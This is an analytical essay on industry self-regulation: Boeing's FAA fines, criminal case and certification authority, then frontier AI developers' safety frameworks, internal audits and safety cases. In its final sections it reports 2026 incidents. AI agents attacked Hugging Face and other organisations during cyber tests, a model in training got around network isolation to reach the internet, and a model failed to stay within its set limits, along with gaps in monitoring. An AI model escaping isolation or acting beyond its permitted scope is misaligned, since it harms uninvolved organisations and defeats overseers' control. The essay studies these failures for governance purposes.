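When one company's accident hurts the others, they have a reason to create an industry body, but that shared risk does not give the body any power over them. The submersible specialists saw the danger to their industry but could only write a letter. If the studies of Responsible Care after 2005 are right, inspection is not enough either, because an inspector needs demanding standards and someone who will act on a bad result.

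The threat of expulsion works only if a company needs to belong to the industry body, and most chemical companies did business perfectly well outside Responsible Care. A nuclear utility that lost its INPO membership, by contrast, would have to explain itself to its insurer and to the NRC. *Policing pollution*, a study for the Criminology Research Council, argues that most chemical firms may comply voluntarily only if someone can force the few free riders to do the same. Otherwise the compliant firms pay for a good reputation that the free riders also benefit from.

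Researchers cannot say which of the five conditions matters most, because INPO is the only one of these bodies that had all five, and it had them from early on. The evidence is strongest for having a regulator in reserve. INPO reported to the NRC when persuasion failed, and Peach Bottom's owner replaced its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. King and Lenox similarly suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

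If they are right, INPO cannot make up for a weaker NRC. A utility's board listens to INPO partly because the NRC might otherwise close its plant. If the NRC no longer has the experienced staff to recognise a dangerous plant, or the will to shut one, boards will have less reason to act on INPO's warnings.

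## Fines, prosecutions and the loss of delegated authority

Like the NRC, the FAA can enforce its rules. It can fine a manufacturer, take back work it has delegated or limit how many aircraft the company builds, and the Justice Department can prosecute. Boeing has faced all of these since 2015.

### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money gains by complying with a safety rule when

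C < p × F + L

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises a violation, F is the penalty, and L is the company's other expected losses from breaking the rule.

C includes lost production as well as inspectors' wages, because taking more care often slows a factory down. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the Renton factory could not build 57 MAX aircraft a month "with our current safety and quality processes", according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

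L is the expected loss: the costs of repairs, compensation, lawsuits and lost orders, each multiplied by its probability. For example, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) puts the losses from reworking defective 787s at more than $5.8 billion.

Suppose complying with a rule costs $50 million, and breaking it carries a 30 per cent chance of a $12 million penalty. The expected penalty is $3.6 million. If managers believe that breaking the rule also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $5.8 billion loss, the expected loss is $58 million and complying is cheaper. If they put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5.8 million and breaking the rule saves about $41 million. The penalty would have to be about $147 million to remove that saving. When fines are small, the decision depends almost entirely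 on how likely managers think a rare disaster is, and NASA's managers badly underestimated that likelihood.

The condition also treats the company as one person, though the executives who save the $50 million may have left before the company takes the loss. Shareholders have found it hard to make them pay. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against current and former directors and officers over the problems that led to the door-plug accident (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). A month earlier, a federal appeals court had reversed a ruling that let investors sue Boeing as a group over its alleged concealment of safety problems with the MAX (Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

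### What the FAA has fined Boeing

Under its 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing initially paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it missed its targets for improvement. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold) was more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. The first payment was about 0.015 per cent of that, or eight hours of gross profit, and the full $36 million would have been 0.045 per cent, or about a day's worth.

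A better comparison would be with what Boeing saved by breaking the rules, but no public figure exists. Still, the $12 million resolved 13 enforcement reports covering six years, according to Insurance Journal, or less than $1 million each. The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million for not fulfilling terms* (2021) calls the penalty modest but notes that the settlement also required Boeing to change its culture and exceed federal safety requirements. Keeping all those promises could have cost Boeing much more than the fine. But Boeing missed some of its targets, and the FAA also found that some managers had not given compliance enough priority. The agency then collected $5.4 million of the $24 million, less than a quarter.

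| Date | What the penalty was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 13 enforcement reports | $12 million, with $24 million deferred |
| February 2021 | Missed targets and poor compliance under the 2015 settlement | $5.4 million of the deferred sum |
| February 2021 | The two South Carolina interference cases | $1.21 million |
| May 2021 | Unapproved sensors and possibly defective wing parts | $27.2 million, of which $17 million was due within 30 days |
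| January 2026 | Violations from September 2023 to February 2024 | $3.1 million |

The two interference cases concerned the independence that the whole ODA programme depends on. Yet the FAA had asked for only $1,066,665 in one and $184,522 in the other, according to its *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022).

The larger penalty in May 2021 followed the discovery that Boeing had fitted 759 aircraft with equipment containing unapproved sensors. According to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021), Boeing had also submitted about 178 MAX aircraft for certification with wing parts called slat tracks that might not have met the standard. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) sets the total at $27,178,778. Even if all of it had been for the sensors, Boeing would have paid about $36,000 per aircraft.

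The FAA proposed the most recent fine in September 2025, partly for interference with a designee. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority. If so, the FAA could not have made F larger without a change in the law. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). A fine that customers and investors don't hear about adds almost nothing to L.

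### Why most violations bring no fine

From fiscal year 2021 to 2023, the FAA opened nearly 1,100 cases about rule violations by Boeing. Boeing itself had disclosed about 63 per cent of the violations. The FAA waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the company reports it promptly, stops it and prevents it from happening again.

Waiving fines for violations that Boeing reports is reasonable for a regulator that depends on the manufacturer for information, because fining Boeing for every report would encourage it to report less. But the waiver eliminates the fine for most of the violations the FAA knows about, so it works only if inspectors find what Boeing does not report and treat repeated violations more severely.

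The DOT Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in both. Inspectors carried out more than 300 audits in three years, far above the required minimum. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involves more than 6,800 processes, so if each audit had covered a different one, inspectors would have reached only about 4 per cent. Some audits covered more than one process, but others were at suppliers, and inspectors rarely looked at work outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Boeing could also change its schedule without notice.

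FAA guidance requires stronger enforcement for repeated violations, but the agency's case system gave inspectors no easy way to identify them. Of 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory, inspectors classed only three as systemic. They treated one case of deficient work instructions as isolated, although Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. Boeing did not have to find the root cause of violations classed as isolated.

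Boeing's chief financial officer acknowledged after the door-plug accident that "for years, we prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory" over getting the work right. The earlier losses from two fatal crashes and the 787, though very large, had not been enough to change the company's priorities.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. At the same time, it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge after a set period if the company keeps its promises. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, according to PBS's *Boeing will pay $6.6 million to settle FAA allegations* (2021). It also had to improve its compliance with anti-fraud laws over the next three years.

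The department had not consulted the families of the people who died. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, argues their case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the department had violated the families' legal right to be consulted, but he later decided that he had no power to grant a remedy. In December 2023 an appeals court called the families' challenge "premature".

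The door-plug accident happened two days before the agreement's term ended. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal and told the two sides to negotiate again. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked him to dismiss the charge.

The new deal was worth about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for a victims' fund and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. The fund comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people killed. The $455 million, 40 per cent of the total, is a doubtful penalty because Boeing spends it on itself, and a company that had complied from the start would already have paid for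 much of the same work. It therefore belongs largely to C in the deterrence condition.

O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He had earlier said that Boeing's crime might properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in American history. But he found that the law did not let him deny the dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

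Dozens of families appealed, arguing again that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. The appeals court ruled against them unanimously on 31 March 2026. Cassell complains that the same court first told the families they were too early and then that they were too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

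The families disagreed about the deal. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported it and dozens more did not oppose it, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors said a jury might have acquitted Boeing outright. That risk was real, but their argument is weaker because Boeing had agreed to plead guilty the year before.

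A deferred prosecution agreement deters further misconduct mainly through the threat of conviction. The Justice Department judged that Boeing had breached its agreement, yet Boeing still avoided a conviction. The new fine alone was 20 times the first payment under the FAA's 2015 settlement, but another company in the same position could now reasonably expect to pay rather than go to trial.

### The cap on production

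After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and said it would not allow an increase until it was satisfied that quality had improved. In October 2025 it allowed 42 a month. AviationPros says the FAA lifted the cap then, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes 42 as a continuing cap. In May 2026 Boeing passed the FAA's review for 47 a month and began to increase production.

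A production cap can cost a company far more than a fine. If Boeing could have built 42 aircraft a month instead of 38 during the roughly 21 months of the first cap, the cap delayed about 84 deliveries. At just $1 million each, those delays would have cost Boeing about $84 million, or 27 times the $3.1 million fine. The cost of a cap also grows every month until the company satisfies the regulator, whereas improving after a fine does not get the money back. A slower line may also make the aircraft safer, because workers have more time.

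A production cap costs a company nothing if it couldn't build more aircraft anyway. By September 2026, Boeing was taking longer than planned to stabilise 737 MAX production at 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing also had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order in April, so many customers would wait for a late aircraft rather than cancel. Airlines bear part of the cost of waiting, which gives them a reason to press the FAA to relax the cap. Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

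### Taking back the final certificates

The FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft on 26 November 2019, and for new 787s on 15 February 2022. Boeing's designees kept their other work, including engineering approvals. The FAA said in 2019 that it would issue the MAX certificates itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes", according to View from the Wing.

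Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without this certificate, and FAA managers told auditors that designees were most likely to face undue pressure at this last step. Boeing used to be able to send its designees an aircraft at any time, even if they had too little time to inspect it before delivery. The FAA made Boeing schedule inspections in advance, which protected the people deciding whether to issue the certificate from some of the pressure to hurry.

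Withdrawing Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates did not prevent the door-plug accident. The FAA was issuing the certificates itself when Boeing delivered that aircraft in October 2023. But there was no record that anyone had opened the plug, so FAA inspectors had no more reason than Boeing's to look for missing bolts.

### The attempt to return the authority in 2023

In August 2023, five months before that accident, FAA officials began a request to give Boeing its authority back. The official who drafted it said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The DOT Office of Inspector General analysed the 737 inspection data that the same official supplied and found that the average number of issues per inspection rose by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three over the whole period, a statistically significant trend. This does not prove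 that Boeing's work was getting worse, because FAA inspectors may have become better at finding faults, but the data did not support the official's claim of improvement.

There was hardly any evidence about the 787. The FAA had inspected three aircraft, two in July and one in August, before making the request.

The FAA told the auditors it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. The managers who wanted to return it did not know about the FAA's open investigations of undue pressure at Boeing. Of 34 allegations Boeing had reported, the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

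Those managers' one good argument was that the FAA could not see whether Boeing's new procedures for protecting designees worked until designees started doing final inspections again. That was a reason for a limited trial, but the managers had asked to return the authority itself. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug came off.

The auditors recommended specific, measurable criteria, including some from the FAA team that oversees Boeing's designees. The FAA agreed and set itself a deadline of 30 September 2025.

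### What eight months of comparable findings can show

On 29 September 2025, the day before that deadline, the FAA and Boeing began taking turns, week by week, to issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again been able to issue all the certificates for both models.

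The trial was much better evidence than the FAA had in 2023. Boeing's designees and the FAA's inspectors inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a general change in quality would have affected both groups. If the designees had routinely ignored faults to meet delivery dates, they would probably have recorded fewer than the FAA's inspectors did.

But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that its authority depended on the result. Its managers had a strong reason to leave designees alone during the trial, and they have less reason now. Comparable findings also don't show that either group found every fault, since both could miss the same one, as the FAA did with the door plug.

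Serious faults are also too rare for a trial of this length to show which group misses more of them. At 42 MAX aircraft a month, each group would have inspected about 168 aircraft in eight months if the trial had included them all. Suppose FAA inspectors miss a dangerous fault on 1 aircraft in 1,000, and Boeing's designees miss one twice as often. The chance that neither group would miss any during the trial is still about 60 per cent, and their records would then look equally good. The trial can reveal a difference in how the groups handle common faults, but it provides little evidence about the rare ones that matter most.

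The FAA's announcement gave no counts of aircraft or faults, no definition of "comparable" and no pass mark. It also did not mention undue pressure, the subject of the 2025 interference case. The FAA may have met its own criteria, but outsiders cannot check this from the announcement. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports the same comparison, also without figures.

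### The case for inspecting earlier

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued that inspectors would now spend more time where they have the greatest impact, "identifying and addressing potential risks earlier in the manufacturing process". This is the best argument for the decision, and the inspector general's audit of 787 production supports it.

A manufacturer is supposed to carry out a first article inspection on a part from the first production run, to prove that the process can make the part correctly. If the part fails, the manufacturer must fix the process and inspect again. The auditors found a complete inspection for only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections, the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier made 533 sections before its first such inspection. The FAA did not require its inspectors to review these records, and the manager who oversaw 787 production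 did not know that they were incomplete.

Seven sections are too few to prove that the missing inspections caused the errors. But an inspector who asked for the records in 2011, when deliveries began, could have questioned the process before Boeing used it to build hundreds of aircraft. Inspecting finished aircraft reveals such a fault one aircraft at a time, if at all.

The argument depends on the FAA doing the earlier work, and it was still building the tools for this when it returned Boeing's authority to issue certificates. It had set itself deadlines of March 2026 for planning its audits systematically and checking first article inspections, September 2027 for taking the risks of Boeing's suppliers into account, and March 2028 for training inspectors in the new methods. The FAA can withdraw Boeing's authority again, but it would need enough inspectors to take over the final checks, and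 that becomes harder as it moves more of them to other work.

The inspector general is now examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as the German trade site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

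## How AI developers oversee themselves

FAA inspectors did the final checks on Boeing's aircraft after the agency took back the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. By contrast, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that verifying the safety of frontier AI models falls largely to the companies that make them, or to outside evaluators under contract to test the finished product.

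The case for this arrangement resembles the one for delegation in aviation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Because they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies comply.

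Developers set out many of their own rules in safety frameworks, published policies covering the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. By 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024).

### How a test result becomes a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process step by step. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. The table summarises the thresholds for cyberattacks.

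| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important security flaws | Strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |

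OpenAI starts with automated tests that measure the danger indirectly. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools, because an attacker might manage to set up the model the same way. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it. If the tests leave doubt, OpenAI can commission a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

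OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, then reads a report on the results and judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached it. This is reasonable, because the tests are only proxies. But this judgement determines how much protection the model needs, just as the hazard class did for MCAS, and in both cases the company that wants to sell the product has a large say in it.

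For a model that reaches High, the group also reads a report on safeguards, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this, so careful readers of the same report could disagree about whether the model had passed.

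OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This has some logic, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

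### Who can overrule OpenAI's safety staff

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, which it can renew. The leadership can decide without the group, so members cannot delay a release by withholding their advice.

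The reporting line therefore has the same weakness as Boeing's. The people who judge safety owe their roles to managers who want to release the product, and a member who often recommended delay might not be reappointed. This doesn't show that anyone has pressured the group, but its members are company leaders with other jobs, and the framework does not exclude people who run the teams whose models they judge. Like Thiokol's vice president for engineering before the Challenger launch, a member may have to act as both a safety reviewer and a manager.

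The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require it to approve a release beforehand. To use this power, directors have to learn of a problem in time, and they get much of their information from the executives whose decision they might reverse.

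OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. This is a useful protection because someone is more likely to object if more people read the results. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, but OpenAI itself investigates the reports.

OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would begin assessments inside the company. In May it had published a separate document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

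### What is public about Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, looked at how the leading developers govern risk. In a 2024 update, he reports that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some board members. Anthropic had also created a team to show how the company's own methods for controlling its models could fail.

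Schuett could not tell from public information whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had any central function for managing risk. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, but he described it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. None of the three seemed to have a chief risk officer or a risk committee on its board, though he acknowledged they might have kept such arrangements private or used other names.

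These arrangements do not settle the questions that mattered most at Boeing and NASA. A trust that elects directors can influence a company's general course, but the person who runs a safety test may still report to a manager responsible for shipping the model. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often test it during training. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and might play down a worrying result without realising it. Some developers have a separate team test the model again before release, using questions that its builders have not seen.

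### Making the developer prove its case

Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator decides whether to proceed. Everyone starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so inconclusive data about cold O-rings would have been a reason to wait.

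In a safety case, a developer also has to explain why following its own framework makes the model safe, including why it set the thresholds where it did. Showing that it followed the framework is not enough. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. To rule out such a risk from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. Testing cannot provide that, so the developer has to rely largely on an argument for why the model could not or would not cause the harm.

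A long safety case may look convincing even when its assumptions are wrong, and critics say that safety cases can create false confidence because they are so hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The reviewer therefore matters as much as the document, and needs a more complete document than Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS.

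OpenAI has adopted a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit function, as banks and listed companies commonly do. This team checks whether a company's ways of managing risk work. Its members are employees, but the team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

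The proposal uses the Three Lines Model, a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product. The second line is specialists who support and challenge those teams, which is roughly what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it receives from executives.

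At an AI developer, the auditors might look for dangerous capabilities nobody had tested for, question generous interpretations of test results, or hire outsiders to attack the company's security. They could also check whether the developer was following its safety framework. Schuett thinks companies might follow a framework only superficially, because pausing would be so expensive that the people involved have a strong reason to find their safeguards adequate. To check for this, auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents. Employees who feared retaliation could bring their concerns to the auditors.

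Internal audit is a fairly good response to the failures in older industries. NASA's safety staff depended on the budgets of the programmes they checked, and an audit team that answers to the board avoids some of that dependence. But Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and audits would sometimes delay releases. The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud at other companies, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare disasters. He concludes that AI developers should not rely on internal audit alone and that governments will eventually need to regulate them.

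Better information helps only if the board can act on it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some directors reportedly believed he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned and board members resigned after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett thinks it is hard to know what an internal audit team would have changed. An auditor's report might have strengthened the directors' case, but it would not have given them the staff's support.

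*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, including who can override a safety decision. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest. Major releases come about every 110 days, so roughly three would come out between yearly audits. The other two kinds of audit stay current longer, need less specialist knowledge of AI and cause less delay.

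They also consider who should do the work. An outside firm may be more independent, but giving it access to the company's most sensitive information creates a security risk. They favour a compromise in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own frameworks. Outside checks also largely omitted how companies used their most advanced models internally before release.

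### How well developers kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's conduct against a rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

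This looks better for self-regulation than the record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But the forum's members are large companies that may just publish more about their work. The study found that, even after two years, public information left it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil their commitments. A company may therefore score low partly because it disclosed little, and even a high score does not prove that its safeguards work.

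Like Responsible Care's codes, many of the commitments were so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do to satisfy them. No one set up a mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public, so researchers had to work out afterwards what the companies had done. No company faced a penalty under the commitments for a poor score.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also rewrite a commitment. In 2024, according to Schuett, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promised in their safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

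There is a serious argument for a developer pledging to pause only when it has a significant lead. If the most careful developer stops while others carry on, less careful companies will build the most powerful models, and the pause may make everyone less safe. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the pledge gives the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to hurry, which is when the public would most want it.

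The change also shows how little a published framework constrains the developer that wrote it. NASA's booster manager could waive his own launch constraint, and an AI developer can go further and remove the constraint altogether. OpenAI's leadership can amend its framework on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the same way it makes other decisions. The board can reverse an amendment, but no outsider has to approve it.

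### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI kept its pledge to halt at the Critical level, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to interpret it. In July, during a test of their cyber abilities, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

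On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI was much faster and more open about this finding than Boeing had been about its worrying simulator result on MCAS.

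Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

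It is hard to judge whether this fulfilled the pledge. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard. OpenAI paused many tasks involving Astra and let others continue under security rules it had written in the previous weeks, so outsiders had nothing to compare those rules with. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after its warning.

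The new safeguards were nonetheless a substantial burden. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored, and said the security changes had delayed its research. The rules for responding to an alarm were also well designed. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As in a safety case, people who want to continue have to prove that it is safe.

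These measures did not prevent another breach. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The human decision would then be the slowest step, because under the August rules an alert could take up to 30 minutes and the staff's check another 30.

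The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay published that November, said the September pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Its decision to pause anyway is evidence against the view that a developer can stop only if it has a safe lead. But OpenAI now wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which suggests that it does not expect to keep accepting this disadvantage alone.

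OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. This is stronger evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a problem it found before release. Both pauses followed breaches of the company's controls and delayed work that it still intended to do.

### What the companies' own checks missed

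The same year also provided strong evidence against relying on developers to check themselves. Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected. Models at several developers, including Anthropic, reached real organisations' systems during tests. Those organisations had not agreed to take part, yet they bore some of the risk of work meant to make AI safer.

More than a year before the attack, OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Yet its monitoring still had gaps when the attack happened. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. These gaps do not prove that the attack happened in an unmonitored test.

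An internal auditor might have found those gaps. The auditor would have needed access and persistence more than deep knowledge of AI to ask which tests the monitors covered and compare the answer with a list of all the tests. Gomez and colleagues recommend this kind of systems audit, and seven months before the attack they had pointed out that outside checks mostly overlooked models in internal use. An auditor could still have missed the problem, as INPO's visiting experts missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, though a missing monitor should be easier to find than a hidden hole in a reactor lid.

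OpenAI has since changed how it protects each stage of its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, closer monitoring when staff use models internally, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, which removed an immediate danger to outsiders. A long halt would have created a different risk, because a developer that stops testing learns less about what its models can do.

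METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, published reports on the Hugging Face incident, so the public does not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. But investigators who come in after an attack can only explain it, and how much they can explain depends on the records the company kept and agreed to share.

OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government, one of those affected. It learned in August of an incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not inform the government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. Meanwhile, the people responsible for the portal did not know they had a reason to check their systems for damage.

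## Laws and proposals for outside checks on AI developers

In June 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal rules on frontier AI, and all three plans include outside checks on the companies themselves. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much power the outsiders should have.

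Six questions help to tell a strong check from a weak one. Each comes from a failure in an older industry.

- Who chooses the checker? Boeing appointed the designees who approved its designs for the FAA.
- Who pays? NASA's shuttle programme bought its safety services, so its budget determined how much checking it got.
- What must the developer disclose? Boeing has no record of sending the FAA the simulator result that it had itself recorded as catastrophic.
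- To whom does the checker report? Boeing's designees had to take their doubts to the company first.
- Can the checker stop a release? After Columbia, investigators wanted an independent authority that could refuse to waive a safety standard.
- What does a breach cost? The FAA said that $3.1 million was the most it could fine Boeing for months of violations.

### Which rules are law and which are promises

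American law on the subject comes mainly from the states. By August 2026 three of them had laws on safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents, but they can comply without letting anyone outside check their work. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, but only from 2028.

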